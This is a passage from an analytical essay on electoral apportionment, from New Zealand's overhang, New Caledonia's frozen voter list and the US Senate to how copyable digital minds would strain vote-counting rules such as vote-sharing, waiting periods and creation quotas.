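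ACT's leader, David Seymour, blames the Māori seats for the overhang and says ACT may demand a binding referendum on abolishing them, perhaps in November 2027. He also conceded that abolition would not fix the underlying problem (Oliver, 2026, *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*). Any party with strong local candidates can create an overhang. Farrar suggested in August that National could split into two parties, one seeking only party votes and the other only local seats, and gain 30 to 40 extra members. That gain would be another case of the splitting bonus, in a system that otherwise gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. A country could remove the bonus by changing how it treats surplus seats, without changing the Māori roll.

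### New Caledonia's closed list of voters

France has protected the Kanak, the indigenous people of its Pacific territory of New Caledonia, by restricting who may vote. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 set up a gradual transfer of powers and reserved provincial elections for people with long-standing ties to the territory. These elections also choose the territory's Congress. French citizens who do not qualify can still vote for the French president and for their mayor.

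The restriction addressed a fear that the French government would encourage people to move to New Caledonia to change the result of a vote, which it could have done under an ordinary franchise. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, had recommended mass immigration from France to keep Kanak nationalists in the minority.

At first it was unclear whether the list was frozen. Canayer (2026) recounts the dispute in a report for the French Senate, *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*. In 1999 the Constitutional Council interpreted the Accord as creating a sliding list, which newcomers could join after ten years' residence, no matter when they had arrived. A 2007 constitutional amendment overruled this interpretation. From then on, with few exceptions, only people who had arrived before the end of 1998, or whose parents had, could qualify.

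If the same number of adults arrives every year and stays, a sliding list always excludes about ten years' worth of arrivals. A frozen list excludes everyone who has arrived since the cut-off, and eventually their locally born children too, so the excluded group keeps growing, as Canayer's figures show.

| | Voters admitted to provincial elections | Voters excluded | Excluded share of all voters |
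|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 108,441 | 8,738 | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 135,250 | 18,208 | 11.9% |
| 2019 | 169,635 | 40,957 | 19.4% |
| April 2026 | 181,188 | 37,492 | 17.1% |

An excluded resident's vote weight is zero, a harsher inequality than any ratio between Kerala and Bihar. Defenders of the list argue that it defines the people France is supposed to be decolonising, and that a colonising power should not be able to outvote them with its own citizens. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence member of the French parliament, calls the list an instrument of peace and denies that it is a communal privilege, according to Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The case for excluding somebody who arrived last year is strong, but it is much weaker for a 25-year-old who was born in Nouméa and has never lived anywhere else.

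In 2024 the French government tried to restore a sliding list by amending the constitution. The bill would have admitted everyone born in the territory and any French citizen with ten years' unbroken residence. The National Assembly approved it on 14 May, and severe riots followed. Tjibaou later told one of the Assembly's committees that debating the bill had triggered the uprising. Maclellan (2026), in *Loyalist surge in New Caledonia, but Congress remains balanced*, describes six months of clashes between Kanak protesters and French security forces. The government abandoned the bill.

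Attempts at a wider settlement also failed. Parties signed an agreement at Bougival in July 2025 that would have created a Caledonian nationality and opened the list to more residents, but the main pro-independence coalition, the FLNKS, withdrew its support within weeks. The National Assembly rejected the resulting constitutional bill on 2 April 2026. The Constitutional Council had upheld the restricted electorate in September 2025, according to a statement from Sénateurs CRCE (2025), a left-wing group in the French Senate.

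In May 2026 the French parliament passed a smaller change, which added people born in New Caledonia to the electoral list, 10,575 voters by the official estimate. About 4,100 of them were Kanak under customary civil law, so the measure did not add only loyalist voters. An amendment to admit the spouses of eligible voters lost by one vote, according to Enbata. Philippe Gomès, a centrist politician who favoured including spouses, had warned that doing so could provoke a new insurrection. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 28 May, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) reported that 10,519 people joined the list in time for the election on 28 June. If the total electorate stayed the same, this reduced the excluded share to about 12 percent.

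The list provides half of the protection, and the allocation of seats in Congress provides the other half. The Southern Province has 32 seats, the Northern Province 15 and the Loyalty Islands 7. The South, which mostly opposes independence, has about three-quarters of the people but only 59 percent of the seats. Residents of the other two provinces, where Kanak parties are strong, therefore have about twice the vote weight of residents of the South. In June the loyalist alliance gained more than 12,000 votes in the South, but Maclellan expected the balance in Congress to stay close to what it had been since 2019.

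Talks on the territory's future are suspended. *Avenir institutionnel* (2026), in Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, reports that in late November 2026 the French overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, agreed to respect the local parties' wish not to resume talks before President Macron's term ends. She added that this did not mean leaving everything as it was, and mentioned possible changes to the law on the territory's institutions. The presidential election is in April and May 2027. Until there is an agreement to add more people, the electoral list consists of the 1998 electorate, the descendants who qualify through it, and people born in the territory.

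A frozen list is hard to manipulate by adding people, which is why the independence movement values it. A government could bring in 50,000 settlers, and none of them would get a provincial vote. The government can still try to change the conditions for joining the list, so both sides focus on those conditions. Adding everyone born locally also lets newcomers slowly add voters, because the children they have there will qualify at 18.

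### Two chambers that must agree

The United States allocates House seats by population and Senate seats equally among states, rather than combining the two principles in one formula. A bill must pass both chambers.

Suppose that the Uplands and the Coast did the same, with an indexed lower house of 100 and an upper house of ten members from each region. After one generation the Coast has 75 seats in the lower house and can pass any bill there, but the Uplands' ten members can block it in the upper house by tying the vote. The Uplands keep this veto even if their share of the population falls to 1 percent, and the Coast's people are still fully represented in one chamber. Of the rules here that leave every citizen with a vote, this one gives founders who worry about future birth rates the most complete protection.

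But a veto can only preserve existing law. The Uplands cannot pass a budget or repeal an old law that hurts them without winning votes from the Coast. If the law already favours the Coast, the upper house protects that advantage too. Pairing the chambers makes every change harder, which benefits whichever side prefers the present law.

The Senate's equal seats also protect states, which is different from protecting minorities. The House passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but southern senators stopped each one in the name of states' rights by filibustering or threatening to. The Black southerners whom the bills would have helped were a minority in the country and in most of their states, and most of them could not vote for a senator.

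Inequality in the Senate has grown, as it would under any freeze. Virginia, the most populous state in 1790, had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, the least populous. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. In the 2020 census, the 26 least populous states, which can elect a majority of the Senate, had about 18 percent of the people in the fifty states. The nine most populous had just over half and elect 18 of the 100 senators.

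This matters most where the House has no vote. The Senate alone confirms federal judges and approves treaties, so a majority from small states, working with the president, can fill the Supreme Court without the agreement of anyone who represents people by population. A country that wanted the pairing to work only as a veto would have to give both chambers a say in appointments.

Nobody can gain Senate seats by having children or moving people into a state, but creating a new state adds two. In 1889 the Dakota Territory entered the Union as two states, giving its residents four senators instead of two. Republicans had pressed for the division and expected to win the seats. The Constitution allows a new state to be formed from an existing one only if that state's legislature and Congress consent. California could triple its Senate seats by dividing into three states, but it would need the votes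 of members of Congress whose own states would lose influence.

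## What copying does to each rule

Splitting California into three states would require political approval, but a digital mind would need only spare hardware to become three. Shulman and Bostrom argue that exact copying could compress several centuries of human population growth into a fraction of one lifetime. A population growing at 1 percent a year takes almost 700 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every year takes ten.

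### What limits the growth

Hardware sets the first limit on the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. Competition between copies could then push their wages down towards the cost of running them, after which their numbers could grow only as fast as chips and electricity became cheaper or more plentiful.

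*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they are conscious. Shiller regards such systems as still largely hypothetical. The median estimates are 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. At those figures, the population would double about every ten and a half months from 2030 to 2035, then grow only about fivefold over the next fifteen years. The estimates are extremely uncertain, and the upper estimate for 2050 is 91 billion.

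Shiller doubts that computing power will be the main constraint. Nvidia's capacity to supply leading AI chips has been doubling every ten months, and 1 percent of the world's electricity would cost less than $100 billion a year. Demand matters more, and Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to meet needs they already have, so the digital minds in the median estimates are largely virtual friends and assistants. A country that gave digital minds seats according to their number would give people another reason to build them, so its digital population could grow well beyond these estimates.

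The number of digital minds that could run also depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Shiller uses an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) basic operations a second. A small language model needs about one seven-hundredth as much. If 0.01 percent of the world's AI computing power went to digital minds in 2030, Shiller's moderate scenario would allow 44 million minds that each needed as much as the small model, or 62,000 that each needed as much as a human brain.

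The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed expected even faster growth. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. In their median estimates, digital minds' total welfare capacity (how much they can be benefited or harmed) would match that of a million humans after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Going from a million to a billion in three years means doubling about every three and a half months. But one digital mind might have much more welfare capacity than one human, so these are not estimates of how many minds there would be. A trillion minds that each needed as much computing power as a human brain would together need about thirty times all the AI computing power in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050.

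Companies in 2026 already run hundreds of AI agents for hours at a time. Starting hundreds of instances of one program is now routine, although this doesn't make the agents minds.

### One growing population under each rule

*Ideas wanted*, an early forum post from the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked what happens to "one person, one vote" when one person can be copied many times. The answer depends partly on how a country shares out its seats.

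The table shows how many of 100 seats digital minds hold under each rule in a hypothetical country that starts with 9 million humans and 1 million digital minds. The human population stays the same, and the digital population doubles every year. The base rule again guarantees each group ten seats. The last column shows the ratio of a human vote's weight to a digital vote's weight after ten years.

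| | Start | 3 years | 4 years | 9 years | 10 years | Human vote's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital share of population | 10% | 47% | 64% | 98% | 99% | |
| Fixed shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Count every ten years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 99 | about 1 |
| Count every year | 10 | 47 | 64 | 98 | 99 | about 1 |
| Square-root weights | 25 | 49 | 57 | 88 | 91 | about 11 |
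| Base of ten each | 18 | 48 | 61 | 89 | 89 | about 14 |
| Count every year, cap of 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | about 265 |

Under fixed shares, the ratio of vote weights doubles every year. India's freeze took half a century to give a vote in Kerala 1.85 times the weight of a vote in Bihar. The country in this example would pass that ratio in eleven months. After ten years, more than a billion digital minds would have only ten of the 100 members of parliament, and might see little reason to obey the other ninety. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, point out that people have reason to cooperate on fair terms partly because nobody is strong enough to dominate everybody else. They leave open whether this would be true of persons who could easily copy themselves.

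A count every ten years has the same effect as a freeze until the tenth year, when humans lose 89 seats at once. Human members would have nine years to block that reapportionment and a strong reason to do so. The US Congress spent the 1920s unable to agree on one that would have moved twelve seats.

Yearly counts spread out the change but leave little time to respond. Digital minds outnumber humans after about three years and two months, so they gain a majority at the fourth count. At the fifth, they hold 78 seats, enough to amend a constitution that requires a two-thirds vote. The digital population needs to double only once more to go from half of the total to two-thirds, so any protection for humans that depended on a two-thirds vote would outlast the human majority by about a year.

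If a state's population doubles every year, even a yearly count lets vote weights drift further than human federations are used to. When one state grows 1 percent a year faster than another, their vote weights drift apart by about a tenth between ten-yearly censuses. To keep the drift that small with yearly doubling, the country would need a new count every 50 days.

Square-root weights favour the smaller group, so the digital minds begin with 25 seats instead of 10. The rule favours humans once they are the smaller group, but they still lose their majority on the same date as under the base rule, because with only two groups the square roots become equal when the populations do. The square root does delay a two-thirds digital majority by a year, because the digital population has to be four times the human one instead of twice.

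Digital minds could also exploit the square-root rule's bonus for splitting. If the original million registered as ten groups of 100,000, they would have 51 percent of the total weight before making any copies.

The cap takes effect in the second year and from then on works like a freeze that started the digital minds at a higher share. Somebody would have to choose the cap, and nothing about the population sizes favors 30 over 20 or 45. Enlarging the parliament wouldn't work here, although enlarging the House kept American states from losing seats for decades. Under full indexing, keeping 90 human members would require a parliament of 250 seats after four years and 10,330 after ten.

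Starting with fewer digital minds would delay these dates less than one might expect. A single mind whose lineage doubled every year would outnumber 9 million humans in just over 23 years. Doubling could also be faster. Karnofsky suggests in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that an economy that could copy people might double in size every year or even every month. If the digital population in the illustration doubled monthly, it would become a majority in fourteen weeks.

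### Copies made for census day

The illustration assumes that copies keep running. But an indexed rule counts whoever exists on a particular date, so a digital mind or its owner could make copies the evening before and delete them the morning after. These copies would be real minds, unlike the false names in a Sybil attack.

The price of a seat is the number of extra copies it takes multiplied by the cost of running each one for the day. If humans number H and digital minds want a share s of the seats, they need a population of

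H × s ÷ (1 − s).

Shiller's figures give a rough idea of the cost. One of Nvidia's B100 chips can do up to 3.5 thousand trillion operations a second and draws 700 watts, so a mind that needed as much computing as a human brain would use about 200 watts. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about a dollar a day. The table uses $10 a day to allow for chips, cooling and idle time.

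| Digital seats wanted | Extra copies on census day | Cost at $10 a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 112,000 | $1.1 million |
| 51 | 8.4 million | $84 million |
| 67 | 17.3 million | $173 million |
| 90 | 80 million | $800 million |
| 99 | 890 million | $8.9 billion |

Each additional seat costs more than the last because the copies also enlarge the total population. A majority therefore costs far less than near-total control. With a count every ten years, $84 million would buy control of parliament for a decade, or about $2 million per seat gained.

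Hardware could be a bigger obstacle than money. Running 8.4 million brain-sized copies at full speed would take about 2.4 million chips, roughly half of Shiller's estimate of current yearly world production. If a mind needed no more computing than the small language model, about 3,300 chips would be enough. AI chips' performance per dollar has been rising by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, the same copies would cost about a fourteenth as much at the next census, ten years later.

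A surprise census date would force anyone buying seats to keep the copies running for longer. Averaging the population over the whole decade would be a stronger deterrent, because holding a majority would then mean running the 8.4 million extra copies every day for ten years, at a cost of about $300 billion. A population that was really growing would lose much less from the averaging. In the illustration, the digital minds would get 94 seats in the tenth year instead of 99.

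A long residence requirement would be a cruder remedy. Newcomers to New Caledonia would have had to wait ten years under a sliding list. If minds likewise counted only after existing for ten years, only the original million would qualify in the tenth year, and the digital minds would be back at ten seats.

None of these measures stops someone from gaining seats by running copies that pay for themselves. If a company's copies do enough work to cover the cost of their hardware, it can run them all decade and gain any seats they bring at no extra cost.

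Anyone who wants the copies to be represented should also have to explain why deleting them soon afterward isn't mass killing. *New in Draft*, a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, suggests that the death of a duplicated AI might be a matter of degree, depending on how far the duplicate has diverged from the original. By that standard, deleting a one-day-old copy would be a small loss, but then it is hard to argue that the copy was a full additional person when the census counted it.

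The buyer might avoid the question by keeping the copies. Karnofsky describes temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly and cheaply. Running a brain-sized copy at a thousandth of normal speed would use about 35 cents of electricity a year, and the copy would still exist at the next census.

Saved copies that aren't running are an even harder case. If the census counted them, as it might count a resident in a coma, gaining a seat would require only storage space. If it didn't, a mind paused on census day would lose its representation, and an owner could remove a troublesome mind from the count by switching it off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions for good, with a ban on reloading copies that object to being reloaded. Counting saved copies would give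 owners a reason to keep files of minds that had asked not to be reloaded.

### Lives shorter than a parliament

Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to shorten digital lives. An owner can delete a mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware, so very large numbers of short lives could become normal. If the population stayed at the original million but owners replaced every mind once a month, 120 million minds would have lived in the country over ten years.

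Although a census would show a stable population, none of the minds that elected a parliament would still exist a month later, so its laws would then apply only to minds that had no part in electing it. If new minds had to wait more than a month before voting, none of them would ever be able to vote.

Fixed shares limit how many seats the digital minds have, but they don't stop an owner from choosing who votes for those seats. The owner could replace dissatisfied minds with a version that likes the present members, and control ten seats as securely as the Pitt family controlled Old Sarum.

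Some minds might not have clear beginnings and ends. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a being that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday with all their memories. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the copies go on to lead separate lives. If each copy had a full vote, the being could divide just before an election to get its candidate elected. A census would correctly count one person on Monday and a thousand on Tuesday.

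### Minds that run at different speeds

Shulman and Bostrom think that, with enough hardware, humanlike digital minds could run thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than human minds. At first, doubling a mind's speed would take roughly twice the hardware. The same machines could therefore run one mind at a thousand times human speed, a thousand minds at human speed, or a million minds at a thousandth of human speed.

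If the census counts each mind as one, it rewards running as many minds as possible as slowly as possible. In the illustration, the digital population could go from 1 million to 1,024 million without any new processors if every mind ran at 1/1,024 of its original speed and so experienced about 84 seconds per day. Each copy would still need its own memory, but processors and power would no longer limit the count.

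The alternative is to count the time that minds experience. Running more minds at slower speeds would then add no representation, because a thousand minds at a thousandth of normal speed would count as one. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure of how much a digital mind gains from a longer life. It is less convincing as a basis for political power. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would count as a thousand people. Its owner could increase its weight by buying more hardware, so seats would in effect depend on computing power, and therefore on wealth.

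Fast minds would also find ordinary elections too infrequent. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a five-year parliament would last 5,000 subjective years. Schwitzgebel raises the same difficulty about prison sentences and waiting times.

Many digital minds would be idle most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, because most people don't spend much longer than that with their friends. Six hours is 1/28 of a week, so a census of existing virtual friends would count about 28 times as many as a census of running ones, even if nobody tried to manipulate either count.

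### Copies that vote alike

Recent copies have the same memories and values, so if they also receive the same information, they will probably vote the same way, more reliably than people in the same family or party. If ten digital members always vote together and the ninety human members divide 48 to 42, the digital members decide the result. They do so whenever neither human side has 51 votes, which could happen often in a closely divided country. A freeze would therefore protect humans from being outvoted only while they stayed fairly united.

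Copying also undermines the reasoning behind the square root rule, which assumes that people vote independently. Identical copies would all vote the same way, and in that case Penrose's method gives weights proportional to population. A billion copies would then have the power of a billion people, even though they are really making one decision. If voting is meant to combine separate judgments, the second copy's vote adds almost nothing, but if it is meant to protect separate interests, the second copy may have as much to lose as the first. How far copies have diverged matters a great deal for combining judgments and much less for protecting interests.

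Identical voters would be easier to manipulate, too. Karnofsky suggests that digital people could check their own biases by having copies hear the same argument from different speakers. A campaign with access to one copy could similarly test thousands of speeches on it, then give the most persuasive one to a million others. Secret ballots would offer little protection, since anyone could ask a voter's copy how the voter was likely to vote.

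Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. Copies might have to share a vote, for example. Such a rule would limit the gain from making copies, but without a way to distinguish recent copies from old ones, it would have to treat two copies that separated yesterday the same as two that separated thirty years ago.

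### If humans dwindle and keep their seats

A freeze can produce the same inequality without any copying. Suppose the digital population stays at 1 million while the human population falls from 9 million to 9,000. Humans keep their 90 seats, or one for every hundred people, and a human vote has a thousand times the weight of a digital one. Under full indexing, humans would be entitled to 0.9 of a seat, which rounds up to one.

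At a decline of 1 percent a year, low birth rates alone would take almost 700 years to do this. It could happen much faster if humans became digital. Karnofsky's main example of a digital person is a simulation of a particular human's brain. Under fixed shares, anyone who gave up their body for such a life would move from the group with 90 seats to the group with 10, and each departure would give more power to the few who stayed behind. The country would also have to decide whether a human who had changed form still belonged to the human group. A person who kept a human vote and then made copies could bring copying into the group that the freeze was supposed to protect.

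A tiny human electorate would be easy to capture. If the seats were divided evenly, about a hundred people would choose each human member. A wealthy company or digital lineage could offer all of them a comfortable life in return for their votes, and might then control seats that humans still held.

Shulman and Bostrom offer one defence of special treatment for humans by comparing it to the common view that societies may protect minorities whose needs are expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. They also suggest that humans could flourish with as little as 0.01 percent of the resources in a very rich digital economy. This is a good argument for guaranteeing humans an income and legal protection, but a much weaker one for the 90 seats, because a society can support the elderly or the royal family without giving them a permanent majority in parliament.

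One proposed test for such arrangements is whether they would be acceptable between groups that weren't digital. A few reserved seats, or a veto over laws that threatened the smaller group's survival, would probably pass, since many countries protect human minorities in similar ways. A rule that let nine thousand people outvote a million because their ancestors had once been the majority probably would not.

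## Proposals for giving votes to minds that can be copied

Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a chosen cause, a country has to modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds. Their 2020 paper briefly suggests measures of both kinds. Copies might have to share their creator's vote, and anyone who wanted to make a new mind might need a permit or have to post a bond. Other writers would make copies wait before they could vote, and some would give AI systems no vote at all.

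### A test and two principles

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging such rules by asking whether people would endorse them for non-digital minds in a similar position. They imagine a reactor that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. A society with one would probably limit its use, because people would otherwise make children they couldn't support and bankrupt the welfare system. If humans would accept that limit for themselves, a similar limit on digital minds doesn't single them out.

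Two principles go with the test. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same standard to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

Neither principle requires an equal vote. Children and foreign citizens have the same moral status as adult citizens, but most countries don't let them vote in national elections. A mind that can make a thousand copies of itself overnight also functions differently from a human, so special rules for copying need not violate either principle.

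The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the first principle covers only beings that have the same conscious experience. Someone who believes consciousness requires biological neurons can therefore accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

The test also has a weakness, because most people who imagine being able to copy themselves will picture themselves as the one making the copies. A fairer version would also ask what they would accept if they might wake up as the thousandth copy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that such exercises can achieve much. Rawls's version, the veil of ignorance, requires people to consider every place in society they might occupy, but a human may be unable to take the standpoint of a person with no inner life. An artificial person trained on a vast amount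 of human writing would probably find it easier to take a human's standpoint.

### Sharing one vote

Shulman and Bostrom suggest, in a single sentence of their paper, that someone who makes duplicates "might have to share their own voting power" with them. A similar idea came up in 2013, when Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute asked an online forum how democracy could work among ems. Ems are human minds emulated in software, and the economist Robin Hanson had been studying what their economy would look like. In the forum's version, everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who is copied shares that one vote with their copies.

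Vote-sharing makes it pointless to create copies for an election or a census. It also fixes each lineage's total representation. The country in the last section starts with 9 million humans and 1 million digital minds. After ten yearly doublings, it has 1,024 million digital minds sharing 1 million votes, or 1/1,024 of a vote each. Fixed seats would produce the same ratio.

Humans, however, could still gain votes by having children. If the human population doubled while each digital lineage kept its one vote, the digital share of the vote would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent. One defense of this difference is that a child is a new person, while a copy starts out as an existing one. But under that reasoning, a company could train a mind from scratch, or alter a copy slightly, and claim a full vote for it. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every manufactured mind, including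 those that have no original to share a vote with.

How the copies divide the vote also matters. Suppose an original makes ten copies, one after another, and gives each half of its remaining vote. The first copy gets half a vote, the second a quarter, and the tenth 1/1,024, which is also what the original has left. This rule works like a freeze inside the lineage. Equal division would give all eleven minds 1/11 each, but it works like an indexed rule and encourages the same race to copy, because any of them could gain by making more copies. If one made 989, it and its copies would have 99 percent of the lineage's vote.

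Under halving, a copy with 1/1,024 of a vote has to obey the same laws as everyone else, and it didn't ask to exist. Voters in Bihar have a similar complaint, because their votes lost weight through other people's decisions. But unlike a child, an exact copy remembers making each decision that reduced its vote, and knowing that it would wake up with a smaller vote whichever copy it turned out to be. This answers much of the complaint if minds copy themselves freely, but none of it if an owner makes the copies.

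Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* (2016) that most ems would be copies of a fairly small number of people, since employers would keep copying the best workers. If all the copies of one person shared a single vote, a billion ems copied from a thousand people would have only a thousand votes between them.

A vote can be divided among a mind's copies, but a minimum income can't, because a hundredth of what a mind needs to run isn't enough to run it. A country could count lineages in elections, but it would have to count individual minds when deciding how many need support.

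### One person or many

Sharing one vote among 1,024 copies satisfies "one person, one vote" if the copies are one person running in 1,024 places, but if they are 1,024 persons, it gives each of them only 1/1,024 of a vote. Saved versions also complicate the count because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, an artificial person could restore itself from one. A mind restored from a version saved the day before an election would not remember voting, and could ask to vote again.

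Bostrom and Shulman claim that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. They also suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self. Both claims can be true, so a thousand copies could count a thousand times when a government decides whether to relieve their suffering, but only once in an election.

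Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of voting, as the philosopher Jeff Sebo says in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*. If an election only adds up preferences, it doesn't matter that many voters reached theirs in the same way, just as identical twins who agree still get a vote each.

Personal identity may not settle how many votes copies should get, even in principle. Copies start out alike and grow apart, so a rule that suits them on the first day will fit badly after thirty years. This suggests giving them a shared vote at first and separate votes later.

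### Votes after a waiting period

One reply to Armstrong suggested giving copies a vote after they had had some time to diverge. Parents can similarly teach their children their own values, but the children have to wait 18 years to vote.

Requiring a mind to have existed for 18 years before it can vote would delay a digital majority but not prevent it. In the country above, where the digital population doubles every year, the majority would arrive after about 21 years instead of three. A lineage or company that planned ahead would make its copies early and keep them running until they qualified.

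The state would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years a mind experiences. A mind that ran at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week. Counting calendar years would stop it from qualifying that quickly, but an owner could then make a copy, pause it for 18 years and switch it on as an unchanged, qualified voter. The rule would need to set a minimum for both. Even then, copies would not have to diverge. Owners could give them the same information every day, and minds that wanted to keep their lineage's political influence could choose to stay alike.

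A test of whether copies had really diverged would be easier to cheat. If officials compared memories, copies could read different novels and keep the same politics. If they compared political opinions, the state would be deciding which opinions earned a vote, and copies could pretend to disagree. Asking the minds about themselves would also be unreliable. The median expert in Caviola and Saad's survey expected about 12 percent of digital minds to systematically and falsely deny having experiences, and anyone who could train a mind to do that could also train it to claim independence.

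The waiting period passes Shulman and Bostrom's test, since humans already accept one for their children. The divergence test fails it because no democracy asks twins, or married couples who always vote alike, to prove that they think separately. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object more generally to examining the minds of prospective citizens, because it would insult even those who passed.

### Limits on copying

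A country could instead leave voting rights unchanged and control the number of voters. Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways to do this. Prospective parents might post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or the state might issue reproductive permits under a quota.

A bond would make buying an election much more expensive. At the earlier figure of $10 a day, a copy costs $3,650 a year to run, so a bond that paid this indefinitely from a 3 percent return would have to be about $122,000. The 8.4 million extra copies needed for a majority would require about $1 trillion in bonds, compared with $84 million for running them on census day. But the bond is meant to protect the welfare system, and a copy that supports itself would cost that system nothing and still have a vote. The bond would also shrink as computing became cheaper.

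A quota directly limits how many digital minds can be created. If the digital population could grow by only 1 percent a year, a million minds would take about 220 years to catch up with 9 million humans. The result resembles a freeze, but every existing mind has a full vote, so in this respect a quota is fairer than vote-sharing. It burdens minds that want to reproduce and can't. Shulman and Bostrom concede that it would infringe reproductive liberty if a government applied it to humans as they are now, but they think humans who owned the garden-waste reactor would accept it.

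Enforcing the quota would mean monitoring computers, since that is where copying takes place. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a mind, including privately owned machines. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reported any crime and then erased its memory of everything else. Its source code could be public for everyone to check. They admit that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. The inspectors would also decide, in effect, who counted for electoral purposes, which would take a lot of trust, as Nigeria's census disputes suggest. Even with inspections, a neighbouring country without a quota could make the copies and send them over as immigrants.

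The hardest cases are the unlicensed copies that inspectors find. Deleting them would kill minds for an offence their makers committed, but giving them full votes would reward that offence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power, to reduce the incentive to make them. Such copies would then have fewer rights than identical minds with a legal origin, which looks like what the ontogeny principle was meant to prevent. Bostrom and Shulman reply that beings with equal moral status need not be treated equally in every respect, and that there can be overriding practical reasons to treat them differently.

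Their reply fits the wording of the principle but fits badly with their own test. Democracies don't take the vote from people whose parents broke a law by having them. Punishing whoever made the illegal copy would be better. One participant in Armstrong's discussion proposed transferring the maker's property and legal rights to the copy, but another objected that an em would have no reason to care which copy held the property and rights. A heavy fine on the whole lineage, or on the company that ordered the copies, would be a stronger deterrent.

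The enforcement questions remain mostly unanswered. The post *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list of propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, likening it to a human declaration of rights adapted to a world that its concepts no longer fit. One of the list's two authors replied in the comments that it was the outline of a book they had abandoned.

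### Full equality

The simplest proposal gives every digital mind that qualifies as a person one full vote and reallocates seats at every population count. Political theorists usually say that a state owes a vote to everyone its decisions affect, or to everyone who must obey its laws. A copy meets both conditions as soon as it starts running, however many other copies exist.

Political control would then pass from humans to digital minds within a few years. Shulman and Bostrom note that the new majority would control welfare payments and the system of property rights. Suppose the example country pays each of its 10 million residents a basic income of $20,000 a year. If the budget stayed the same while the digital population grew for ten years, each resident would get about $194 a year. A digital mind might be able to live on that, but a human couldn't.

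The budget would probably grow, since a billion new workers would produce a lot. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* adds that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and hardly anybody calls this discrimination against people without disabilities. A state could pay humans more on the same grounds. But under full equality, humans would depend on the digital majority to vote for the higher payments.

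One compromise would give digital minds less than a full vote because they may not be conscious, or may matter less. Sebo raises this possibility but worries that it would create perverse hierarchies, with humans giving more weight to humans and AI systems giving more weight to AI systems. Fractional votes also wouldn't protect humans for long. The table shows each rule's effect in the example country after ten years.

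| Rule | Digital minds | Digital share of the vote | A copy's vote, if a human has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-sharing | 1,024 million | 10% | 1/1,024 |
| 18-year wait | 1,024 million | 10% | 0 |
| Quota of 1% growth a year | 1.1 million | 11% | 1 |
| A hundredth of a vote each | 1,024 million | 53% | 1/100 |
| Full equality | 1,024 million | 99% | 1 |

Weighting each of these minds' votes at 1 percent, to reflect a 1 percent chance that they matter, would still have given them a majority. Any fixed discount only delays that majority, because their population keeps doubling.

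Full equality satisfies both non-discrimination principles, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that humans wouldn't choose it for themselves if they could copy themselves. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons, even though they think such persons would be free and equal citizens. They argue that principles of justice written for mortal beings with one body each can't be expected to fit beings that split and merge, and they call for rethinking what each kind of person owes the other. They don't say how many votes a mind that can duplicate itself should have.

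### Seats reserved for humans

Humans could keep a guaranteed share of the seats, with the rest allocated by population. Shulman and Bostrom defend preserving human property rights and "social privilege" as a practical compromise. In a later list, they suggest that existing humanity should control perhaps 10 percent of accessible resources and wealth, but they don't propose a share of seats in either work.

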